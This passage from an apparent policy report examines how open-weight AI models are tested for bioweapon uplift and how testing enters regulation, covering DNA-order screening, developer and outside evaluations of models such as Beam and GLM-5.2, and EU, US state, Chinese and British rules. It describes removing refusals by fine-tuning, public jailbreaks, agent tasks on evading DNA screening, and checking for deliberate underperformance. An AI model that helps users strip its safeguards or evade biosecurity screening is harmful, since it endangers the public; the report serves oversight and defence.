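The danger level for Heron also depends on the other barriers between a novice and a weapon. Guerra's team at RAND (2026) proposes a layered strategy of nine measures, including DNA screening, because any single measure can fail. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the team also regards public health preparedness as a deterrent, presumably because an attacker has less to gain from an outbreak that doctors can contain.

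If these defenses were reliable, a model with more biological knowledge could be released safely. A panel that trusted DNA suppliers to stop nearly every novice might set Heron's danger level at 60 percent instead of 50. Screening is not yet reliable enough to justify that trust. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls current screening uneven. Big Think reports that two US senators introduced a bill in February 2026 to make screening mandatory, with audits and fines, while Britain's guidance was voluntary and the European Union's rules were still a proposal.

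Uneven screening protects less than its average suggests. If four of five suppliers check their customers properly, a buyer who chooses at random has an 80 percent chance of being checked, but an attacker can seek out the fifth. The Belfer Center recommends screening every order longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verifying customers, and requiring suppliers to report failed checks. Reporting could make it harder for a rejected customer to try another supplier.

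The model may also help users get around the screening that is supposed to offset its danger. Guerra counts help in getting around biosecurity controls as a separate risk from help in making a weapon. A developer who relies on screening to justify a higher danger level therefore also has to test whether the tampered model can help users evade it, which Heron's troubleshooting questions do not cover.

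Detection and response reduce the damage after an attack has begun. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (July 2026) called for investment in AI-enabled disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. These measures would help more against a disease that spreads for weeks before it kills thousands than against a toxin that harms its victims within hours.

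Heron's developer should count only defenses that already work and that it can expect to last for the two years its claim covers. Governments can cut a surveillance budget or let a screening rule lapse, and the developer cannot then lower the danger level and take the weights back. If screening becomes universal after Heron's release, the developer can ask the panel for a higher danger level when it tests its next model.

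## What developers and outside testers do today

Heron's developer left gaps in its evidence but still did far more than most real publishers of open weights. Paskov and colleagues reviewed how developers had tested 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that most testing practices were designed for closed models and overlook the risks specific to open weights, so they propose four criteria, PE1 to PE4, for what they call proportional evaluation. Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none.

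The summary of the review does not name the one family. A likely candidate is gpt-oss, since OpenAI tampered with that model before release, took advice from outside reviewers and published the results. Some other developers may have run private tests, which a review of this kind can hardly count, but outsiders can't use private results to decide whether to trust a model.

The low count is consistent with earlier practice. Wallace and colleagues observed in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* that developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. An adversary can remove those refusals within minutes.

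### Recent releases compared

Several prominent models came out after RAND's review period ended. Reflection AI, a US company, describes in detail its biology tests of Beam, its first open-weight model, which has 501 billion parameters. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also gives biology scores for 12 competing open models. GLM-5.2 has had several outside evaluations. For example, the security company Irregular tested the model's hacking ability in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The table compares these models with other recent releases.

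| Model | Developer's own biology tests | Biology tests after tampering | Tests by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam (Reflection AI) | At least seven | No separate section in the technical report | Hacking, resistance to malicious prompts, general red-teaming |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | None on the model card | None on the model card | Biology, by Reflection AI |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Not checked | Not checked | Biology, by CAISI, SaferAI and Reflection AI; hacking, by AISI, Irregular and others |
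| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not checked | Not checked | Biology, by Reflection AI; hacking, by AISI |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Not checked | Not checked | Biology, by Reflection AI |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Not checked | Not checked | Biology, by Reflection AI |
| MiMo-V2.6 (Xiaomi) and Mistral Large 4 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Developers marked "Not checked" may well have published such tests. The last column is also not a complete list, but it shows that a competitor, Reflection AI, supplied the broadest comparison of these models in biology. Reflection AI has a commercial interest in how Beam compares with the others, although it used tests that other organizations could repeat.

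### How Reflection AI tested Beam

Reflection AI tested Beam and the 12 other models on four tests of biological knowledge, including the Virology Capabilities Test and World-Class Biology. It also tested them on two agent tasks, one of which concerns evading the screening of DNA orders, and on BioTIER, a set of prompts that measures refusals, among other things. It ran every automated test three times on each model, at the model's highest reasoning setting.

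The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test is the most general of the four knowledge tests. Its 200 questions cover routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others. SecureBio, which developed the test, reports that a score of 33 percent is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields.

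| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 59.0% |
| Inkling 1T | 51.8% |
| Beam | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47.7% |
| Lowest of the 13 models | 43.2% |
| Expert reference | 33.0% |

All 13 open models beat the expert reference by at least 10 points, including gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, so none of their developers could use this test to support an inability claim. Reflection AI rightly cautions that the scores do not show whether a model can complete laboratory work or improve a user's performance. Exact ranks in the middle of the table also mean little. With 200 questions, Beam's score has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and five models beat it by 4 points or less.

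Reflection AI nevertheless rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited". It defines a Limited model as one that causes "no material shift in the offense-defense balance" and does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The rating therefore describes the risk Beam adds relative to those models, and Beam will be part of the baseline for the next developer that uses the same definition.

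To show that a new model is no more dangerous than its rivals, testers have to tamper with all of them equally. Reflection AI says it ran all the models at their developers' recommended settings, and no section of its safety chapter is devoted to altered versions. Even if Beam as released is no more capable than Kimi K3, an adversary might be able to improve one of them much more than the other.

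Beam's protection against biological misuse seems to depend mostly on refusal training. Reflection AI filtered duplicates, unnecessary personal data and sexual content out of the training data, and says future models will have filters for individual harms. It reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests of all kinds and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. These figures don't apply to copies of Beam whose users have removed the refusals.

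The scoring has two weaknesses. First, Reflection AI counts refusals as wrong answers on three of the four knowledge tests, although it reports them separately on World-Class Biology. Second, the three models that grade the written answers, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, are also among the models being compared, so each helps grade its own answers.

Reflection AI corrected a scoring error that would have been easy to miss. The instructions for the multiple-choice tests included a dollar sign in a placeholder, and some models copied it into their answers. The scoring software then treated correct answers as missing. Without the correction, those models would have scored low for a reason unrelated to biology, and a developer hoping for a low score would have had little incentive to investigate.

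Outsiders also tested Beam before its release. The security company Gray Swan tested how well the model resists malicious prompts, including instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, and Irregular tested its hacking ability. Neither company's work addressed biology, though the separate external red-teaming may have.

### What outsiders learned about GLM-5.2

In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks. The Next Web reports, citing TechCrunch, that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to the same report, although the company had helped Concordia AI write a general risk framework for open-weight models.

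CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models on a private set of sensitive biology questions, so the model must have refused some. Both findings can be right because the testers asked for different things. CAISI saw a similar split in hacking, where GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits. The model may respond more to how a request sounds than to what the work could be used for. In that case, its refusal rate depends largely on how the prompts are worded, and an adversary would describe the work as research.

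CAISI tested biology but did not measure the accuracy of the answers. The closest results come from two general science tests. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and FrontierScience has problems at the level of international science olympiads.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.4% | 73.5% |
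| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 79.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 92.9% | 83.0% |

On GPQA Diamond, all five models are so near the top that the test barely separates them. On FrontierScience, the gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models is 4.5 to 8.5 points, but the standard errors are about 3 points. Neither test covers laboratory troubleshooting or anything specific to weapons. CAISI's evaluation shows that GLM-5.2 is good at science and fairly willing to answer sensitive questions, but not whether its answers to those questions are right, so it remains unclear how much the model could help with a biological attack.

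CAISI also tried public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. In biology, these often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. This does not show that the knowledge is inaccessible, because a clumsy prompt can confuse a model even when removing its refusals might not. Prompting is therefore a poor substitute for tampering with the weights. CAISI had the weights but did not try this.

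### Testing through an interface

Testing a model by running its weights, as CAISI did, is better than testing it through a company's online interface. The company may screen requests, add hidden instructions, or serve a compressed version of the model, and the tester can't separate the effects of these changes from the model's own behavior. CAISI warns that tests run through such services may give different results from its own, especially on safeguards.

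A tester who has only an ordinary interface cannot remove the refusals, train the model further in biology or inspect its internal activity for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. The result therefore applies to the hosted service, which an adversary can avoid by downloading the weights.

Testing a model through its developer's own service can provide useful evidence that the model is unsafe, but much weaker evidence that it is safe. If the model answers every dangerous question, the downloaded version will probably be at least as compliant, because the service can add safeguards that a downloader would leave out. If the service blocks every question, the tester cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter stopped it, and learns almost nothing about what the model knows. The Next Web does not say whether SaferAI ran GLM-5.2 itself or used a hosted version. SaferAI's finding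 that the model refused nothing would be informative in either case, but the capability scores would not represent the worst case.

### Reviewing the developer's method

Outsiders can also examine how a developer tests a model, which takes much less computing power than repeating the tests. METR and other reviewers did this for gpt-oss. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) records 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, and it gave METR its reasons for rejecting the others. METR considered six of its recommendations highly urgent and concluded that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six.

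One of the six concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in written protocols. Scores had already passed the expert baselines on the other three biology evaluations, so ProtocolQA was especially important in deciding whether a model would count as High capability. METR asked for further checks on it. An outside reader can point out how much depends on a single benchmark, which a developer under pressure to release a model could easily overlook.

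Such a review can improve a weak test plan, but it cannot confirm that the developer carried out the plan well. METR judged the final work partly by reading OpenAI's published paper. METR's own account is dated October 23, 2025, eleven weeks after the release, so until then the public had to decide how much to trust the results without it. A developer could publish the reviewers' recommendations and its responses on the same day as the weights with almost no extra work.

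### Why outside testing lags

Computing costs are one obstacle, and Casper and colleagues count them among the difficulties of testing tampered models at scale. Full fine-tuning by a common method needs about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, to hold the weight, the correction that training calculates for it and some running records. For a model the size of Beam, that comes to

501.3 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 8 trillion bytes,

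which would fill 57 high-end processors with 141 billion bytes of memory each. At $2.50 per processor-hour, a week of training would cost about $24,000. This is affordable once. Five attempts on each of 13 models of that size would cost almost $1.6 million, before anyone had paid for staff or data. (Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is much cheaper.)

Outsiders therefore tend to tamper with small models. The main TamperBench comparison, which University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* appears to describe, covered 21 models with at most about eight billion parameters each. Beam is more than 60 times as large as the largest of them. But RAND's team removed the safeguards from several highly capable models at low cost, so size alone does not prevent outside work. Still, a nonprofit that only removed refusals would be testing a less capable model than a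 well-funded adversary could build.

Secrecy is harder to avoid in biology than in most other fields, because published questions might give an attacker ideas. But secrecy also makes it hard to check or combine the work of different testers, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out. For example, CAISI gives the number of questions in its test of malicious hacking requests, the activities they cover and the number of jailbreaks it tried. It describes its biology test in only two sentences and does not give the number of questions. Readers cannot tell whether that test covers the same topics as SaferAI's test of the same model, so they cannot combine the results.

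Testers could publish more about their questions without revealing them, such as how many there are, which stages of an attack they cover, who wrote them and how well experts scored on them. They could also exchange question sets under confidentiality agreements and run them on the same altered model. Teams that had reported different scores could then find out whether the questions, the marking or the tampering caused the difference.

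Casper and colleagues note that model cards often leave out how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power it used to do so. Without these details, an outsider who finds that a filtered model still contains hazardous biological knowledge cannot tell whether the method itself is ineffective or the developer put little effort into it.

Biology tests also need people who can write realistic questions, judge the answers and recognize a dangerous one. Few people can do this, and most of them have other jobs. Hacking tests are easier to automate, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. This may be why GLM-5.2 has had more outside scrutiny in hacking than in biology. Irregular tested the model on whole attack sequences and found that it often completed the early stages but never finished a sequence. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test in biology. Ease of automation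 may also explain why CAISI chose to score answers on detail and not accuracy, since a program can count relevant terms but it takes an expert to check whether an answer is correct.

The last obstacle is time. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after Z.ai had published the weights, and released it on July 17. This was fast for a government body, but too late to inform the decision to publish the model. Four weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It held back that model's weights for two weeks, which would still have been too short for an assessment like CAISI's, even though that assessment involved no tampering.

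Giving outside testers access before release would solve part of this problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice, which gives examples of what outside evaluators should receive, including access to a model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can examine its internal activity immediately and can soon make a version with few safeguards. Developers therefore give up little secrecy by providing both to trusted testers a few months earlier, but they do lose time, which matters when a competitor may release a better model in the meantime.

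Testing a model before release would leave later modified versions unexamined. Casper and colleagues note that different parties in different countries often modify an open-weight model in several rounds, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for any harm. A company that improves a model's knowledge of biology for drug research may know nothing about weapons testing, and the original developer may never hear of the new version. An outside body could watch hosting sites for such models and test the most capable ones without needing anyone's permission.

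Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up medical research with AI and to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. Its funding is large compared with the $1.9 million that the biggest public laboratory trial cost, but nobody has said how much will go to testing. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed, and Google DeepMind has offered trusted access to its own. The lab's value for testing open-weight models will depend on whether it also spends money on altering the best downloadable models and measuring what the altered versions can do.

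## How evaluations enter regulation

Outside testers such as CAISI and METR depend on public money or developers' cooperation. A law can require developers to test their models or attach consequences to the results. Lawmakers in Europe and three American states have begun to do this, mostly with closed models in mind. Open-weight models are harder to regulate because a regulator who discovers a mistake after release can punish the developer but cannot get the weights back.

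### Five uses of a test result

A test needs to be more reliable the more a rule depends on its result.

| Legal use | What the test must be good enough to do | Cost of a bad test |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | Reveal something about the tampered model | The developer spends money and learns little |
| Duty to publish | Let outside experts judge the method | Readers take a low score for safety |
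| Threshold that triggers safeguards | Detect most models near the danger level | Developers leave out safeguards or add useless ones |
| Condition of release | Separate dangerous models from safe ones with few errors | The regulator blocks useful models or allows an irreversible mistake |
| Evidence of reasonable care in court | Show what a competent developer would have done at the time | The court blames or excuses the wrong developer |

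Evaluations need to be most reliable when a model must pass one before release. Suppose 20 open-weight models a year need permission, and 2 of them are dangerous. The required test stops 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. In an average year it would stop 1.6 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones, so more than half of those stopped would be safe. Over five years, the chance of at least one of the ten dangerous models getting through would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent. If the law only required developers to run the same test and publish the result, a wrong result would do less damage because experts could dispute it, but the test would not stop any model from being released.

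For open-weight models, a threshold that triggers safeguards works much like a condition of release and needs a similarly reliable test. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), a proposal for US policy, reports a 2.53-fold improvement in people's performance in the trials behind Anthropic's stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Those protections work because Anthropic runs the model itself. If an open-weight model crossed such a threshold, its developer could instead filter the training data and train the model again, or keep the weights private.

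Courts can work with less precise test results. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. For example, when a tampering test costs $1 million and an attack would cause $2 billion in damage, skipping the test is careless if running it would have lowered the probability of the attack by more than 0.05 percentage points. A court could decide this without an exact score, using evidence of what the developer could have tested and what it would probably have found. The victims would still have to show that the model contributed to the attack, which would be difficult if the attacker had used an altered copy on a private computer.

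### Which open models the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act exempts models with a free and open-source license from some documentation duties. The exemption does not extend to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Under Article 55, the providers of those models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, whether or not the weights are public. (GLM-5.3 might not qualify for the exemption anyway, since its license puts conditions on some large hosting companies.)

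The Act presumes systemic risk if a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Engineers estimate that number by multiplying six by the parameters the model uses for each token and by the number of training tokens. Many large open models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. A model that used 40 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about

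6 × 40 billion × 30 trillion = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

The model would fall below the threshold even if it outscored virologists at troubleshooting. The Commission can designate such a model on other grounds, including its capabilities, but only if someone notices the model first.

The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code worry more that the computing-power threshold will cover too many models than too few. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 providers, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. They suggest raising it or exploring measures other than computing power. For biology, raising the threshold without adding a capability test would be a mistake, because it would exempt more of the models that small teams can now train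 cheaply.

### What the EU code asks of an evaluation

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. The code's safety chapter lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks among the risks every signatory must assess.

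Several of its provisions together come close to requiring malicious fine-tuning before an open release:

- Signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in their own risk scenarios, and the code lists fine-tuning among the methods.
- They must check how well their safeguards hold up under adversarial pressure, for which the code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example, and take the release strategy into account.
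- They must generally count versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model.

The scenario is the weak point because the developer writes it. A developer that considers only a novice working alone could argue that novices cannot fine-tune a large model, and test only prompts. That would ignore experts who share altered copies. The code requires developers to protect unreleased weights from theft by groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, but it sets no such figure for tampering. Regulators could adopt the same figure, which is close to the budget OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

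Signatories may release a model only if they find its risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that users get around. The developer chooses the margin and judges the result. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives the full report by the time the model goes on the market, or sometimes up to 15 business days later if the developer has supplied an interim version. The office does not have to approve the report before release, so thousands of people may have downloaded the weights before an official reads it.

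The reports must describe how the testers elicited and scored the model's abilities, compare the scores with human baselines where these exist, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who read these samples carefully could find an error like the stray dollar sign in Reflection AI's tests. Developers must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would fail. They must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, and normally every six months for their most capable models.

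### Exceptions to outside testing

The code also requires independent evaluators to test the model. They should get adequate computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. That would be long enough for benchmarks and perhaps one serious tampering attempt, but not for a laboratory trial.

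A developer can go ahead without outside evaluators if it looked for them early and found none who were adequately qualified, but it must then account for the added uncertainty. This exception could apply often, because few people can both tamper with a large model and judge its knowledge of biology.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model on the market before the code came out in July 2025, or a later one that has been through the full assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, but the developer may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk.

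This is a legal version of the marginal claim, and it allows the same drift, because a newly assessed model can become the next reference. Two conditions limit the drift. Developers must use a margin wide enough to cover measurement error, and they must know the reference model well enough to have assessed it themselves. Being able to download a competitor's weights would not be enough if the competitor kept other necessary information private. A fixed reference model would limit the drift more reliably.

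### The Commission's powers and later modifications

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

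For an open-weight model, the power to demand access adds little, because officials can download the weights. The power to request information is more useful, because officials can use it to obtain training records and the results of failed tampering attempts. They also need staff who can use that material. The drafters supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and asked for pay high enough to recruit leading technical experts.

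Responsibility becomes thin once other people modify a model. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model at the 10²⁵ line, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose an adversary spends $1 million on processors at $2.50 an hour, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That buys 400,000 hours, or

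400,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5.8 × 10²³ operations,

which is about a sixth of the threshold. Even the million-dollar adversary would therefore owe the AI Office no evaluation, and neither would a drug company that improved the model's biology for legitimate research. A criminal would ignore the duty anyway, but the company would not. A rule for modifiers that depended on the subject of the training, and not only on its size, would at least reach the company.

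### State laws in America

Most requirements in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. That threshold is ten times the European one, and the model in the example above would have to train on about 14 times as much text to reach 10²⁶. The heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above a set level, which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives as $500 million a year for Illinois. A company with low revenue could therefore escape most of these duties even if its model is dangerous.

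The California and New York laws mainly require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It does not specify malicious fine-tuning as a test. A developer whose framework promises only tests of the model as released can comply by running those tests and describing them truthfully.

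SB 53 sets a lower threshold for harm than OpenAI does. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident, whereas OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands. The law disregards information that people can find in a substantially similar form elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook as the alternative but not a competitor's open weights, which blocks the simplest version of the marginal argument, that similar models already offer the same help.

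New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 requires independent audits. Illinois is the first state to require them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### Auditors in Illinois and California

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). They will also have to hire an independent third party for an audit every year, starting January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's emergency management agency and attorney general oversee the law.

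The auditors will check compliance, which is narrower than safety. If a framework promises 300 refusal tests and the developer runs all 300, an auditor can confirm this without learning what the model does after someone removes the refusals. The developer would pass, and some readers would take the audit as proof that the model was safe. To prevent this, Illinois could require frameworks for open releases to state a tampering budget, a danger level and the number of independent attempts, so that auditors could check the developer's testing against them.

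An annual audit can also come too late for an open-weight model. A company that published a model in February might not have an audit until December, when the findings could only affect its next release.

California chose a voluntary system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating expert auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, but does not require anyone to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

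Developers may pay these auditors at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result, which rules out the most direct conflict of interest. Developers can still choose their auditors, though, so an auditor known for difficult tests may attract fewer clients. The agency must also consider whether an applicant employs people with enough technical expertise, but SB 813 does not require any of them to know biology or how to tamper with a model. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on the standards and could recommend that auditors of open-weight models have both skills.

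SB 813 also affects liability. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failure to meet such a standard does not create liability by itself. This is a sensible compromise while the tests remain unreliable, because developers would look for the easiest audit if passing one gave them immunity. But if the standards omit tampering, a developer could still impress a jury with an audit that provides almost no evidence about the version the attacker used.

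Courts may look beyond California for evidence of what a careful developer does. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that the EU code's safety chapter is a minimum standard of practice and may show which norms will shape expectations worldwide. An American plaintiff could argue that a developer who ignored fine-tuning attacks fell short of a standard that other companies had accepted. The developer could reply that the code is voluntary and foreign, so the argument would probably be strongest against a company that had signed it.

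### Federal policy and proposals

The US government came closest to a rule about tampering in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI defined a class of powerful models to include those that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks well, so a developer could not avoid the definition by training a model to refuse. A draft guide to misuse risk from NIST, the federal standards institute, later quoted the definition. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

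The main federal measure since September 2026 is a voluntary accord. Trump and the heads of six US companies signed it on September 29, and it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The signatories include OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, which have published open weights. No Chinese developer signed, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

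The Counterfactual proposes stronger federal action specifically against biological risk from open-weight models, with four levels of intervention. The first three would apply only if the government concluded that such models posed an unacceptable risk, for example after standardized tests of dangerous capabilities. The author hopes that safeguards will improve enough to make all four levels unnecessary. Waiting for a finding of unacceptable risk protects harmless models from needless restrictions, but the government would need tests that could support that finding and would have to complete them before a dangerous model had spread.

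The proposal also describes two illegal laboratories run by the same person, which police found in Reedley, California, and later in Las Vegas. The Reedley laboratory held thousands of vials of biological material, and the authorities took three years to find the second one despite knowing of possible Las Vegas connections. The proposal cites the cases as evidence that dangerous materials are already within reach, so knowledge may be the remaining obstacle. The cases are at least as good an argument for stricter control of materials, and a rule about laboratories would work whichever model a suspect had downloaded.

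### China and Britain

China's binding rules barely address what a modified model can do. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that China's Interim Measures for generative AI services cover both open and closed models but concentrate on content, intellectual property and users' rights. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they hardly affect an American who downloads Chinese weights. A national safety framework from September 2025 discusses weapons knowledge and the misuse of open models but is not binding.

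This matters to other countries because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. A Chinese rule that required tampering tests before publication would reduce the risk abroad more than most foreign laws. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 shows that a Chinese developer will accept some delay for safety, though the delay was voluntary and concerned hacking rather than biological misuse.

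Britain has a strong testing institute but no power to require tests. Özcan and colleagues expected an AI bill in 2025, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no bill for frontier models.

### Foreign developers and downloaded weights

As written, several of these laws apply to foreign companies. The EU's rules cover any provider that puts a model on the European market, and Crowell & Moring conclude that the state laws cover practically every major frontier developer worldwide, because they apply whenever a model is available to users in those states.

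| Rule | Requires testing after tampering? | Who checks? | Covers foreign developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | In effect, if the developer's scenario includes someone who can fine-tune | The developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office | Yes, if they offer the model in the EU |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Only if the developer's framework promises it | State authorities | Yes, above the computing threshold |
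| Illinois's SB 315 | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Independent auditors and state authorities | Yes, above the computing threshold |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Depends on standards still to come | Auditors that the developer may choose to hire | Only if they volunteer |
| China's Interim Measures | No specific requirement | Chinese authorities | Yes, for public services in mainland China |

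A fine is harder to collect from a laboratory that publishes weights from Beijing and earns nothing abroad than from a company with customers, staff or a data center in Europe. Regulators could still ask hosting sites to remove the model and forbid European companies to offer it, which would limit its commercial use.

License terms are no substitute for testing a model before release. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models although the license forbade it. A recall order would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

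Regulators have the most influence before a developer releases a model's weights, and over developers that want to sell something afterward. They could make access to a large market depend on how a developer tested all its open models, including earlier ones. A company that wanted to sell cloud services in Europe would then have a reason to test its next model by tampering with it before release. The EU can already ask for evidence of such testing if a model falls under the systemic-risk rules. Outside groups apply similar pressure by publishing comparisons. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) measures DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba against the EU code's elicitation standard.

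### False assurance and small developers

Some people will conclude that governments should wait for better tests. A law that required the wrong test could be worse than no law, because developers would get an official-looking result and stop searching for problems. A few years ago, refusal rates would have been an obvious choice for lawmakers, but SPIKE-Bench found them almost unrelated to the risk of a model's answers. Rules also change slowly, so a benchmark written into a statute in 2025 might have been saturated by the time the law took effect.

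This is a good argument against writing particular benchmarks into law, but a weaker one against requiring tests at all. If a model does well on dangerous tasks after cheap tampering, the regulator should require the developer to explain why it is still safe, but should give a poor result little weight unless the testers tried hard to get a better one. The law can also require developers to report how hard the testers tried, which would remain useful as benchmarks changed.

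Cost is a more serious objection. A $1 million tampering test is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and 20 percent for one that earns $5 million. Universities and startups might stop publishing models, and users might turn to foreign models whose developers had tested less. The EU code offers small companies simpler reporting and help from the AI Office, but simpler reporting does not make the test much cheaper.

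A common answer is to impose stricter duties on more capable models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes stricter release conditions for more advanced models, with some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes. This is difficult to apply because nobody knows how capable a model is in biology before testing it. The American laws use computing power and revenue instead because officials can check them easily, but neither measures danger.

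A cheap first test could do the sorting. Every developer above a low size limit would remove its model's refusals and run a private biology test, for perhaps $20,000. Only models that scored within a set distance of the danger level would need the million-dollar tampering test, and only those still in doubt would need a laboratory trial at about $1.9 million. If 20 models a year took the first test, 5 went on to the second and 1 to the third, the total would be

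20 × $20,000 + 5 × $1 million + $1.9 million = $7.3 million.

Putting all 20 through all three stages would cost about $58 million.

The cutoff on the first test has to be well below the danger level, because that test doesn't measure what better tampering would add. Heron gained 13 points between the removal of its refusals and the best million-dollar version, and its developer allowed 8 more for later improvements. A rule based on that one invented case would need a gap of at least 21 points, and 30 would be safer. With a danger level of 50 and a gap of 30, any model that scored above 20 without its refusals would need the full test. That would include Heron, which scored 24, however small the company that made it.

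## How evaluations could enter insurance

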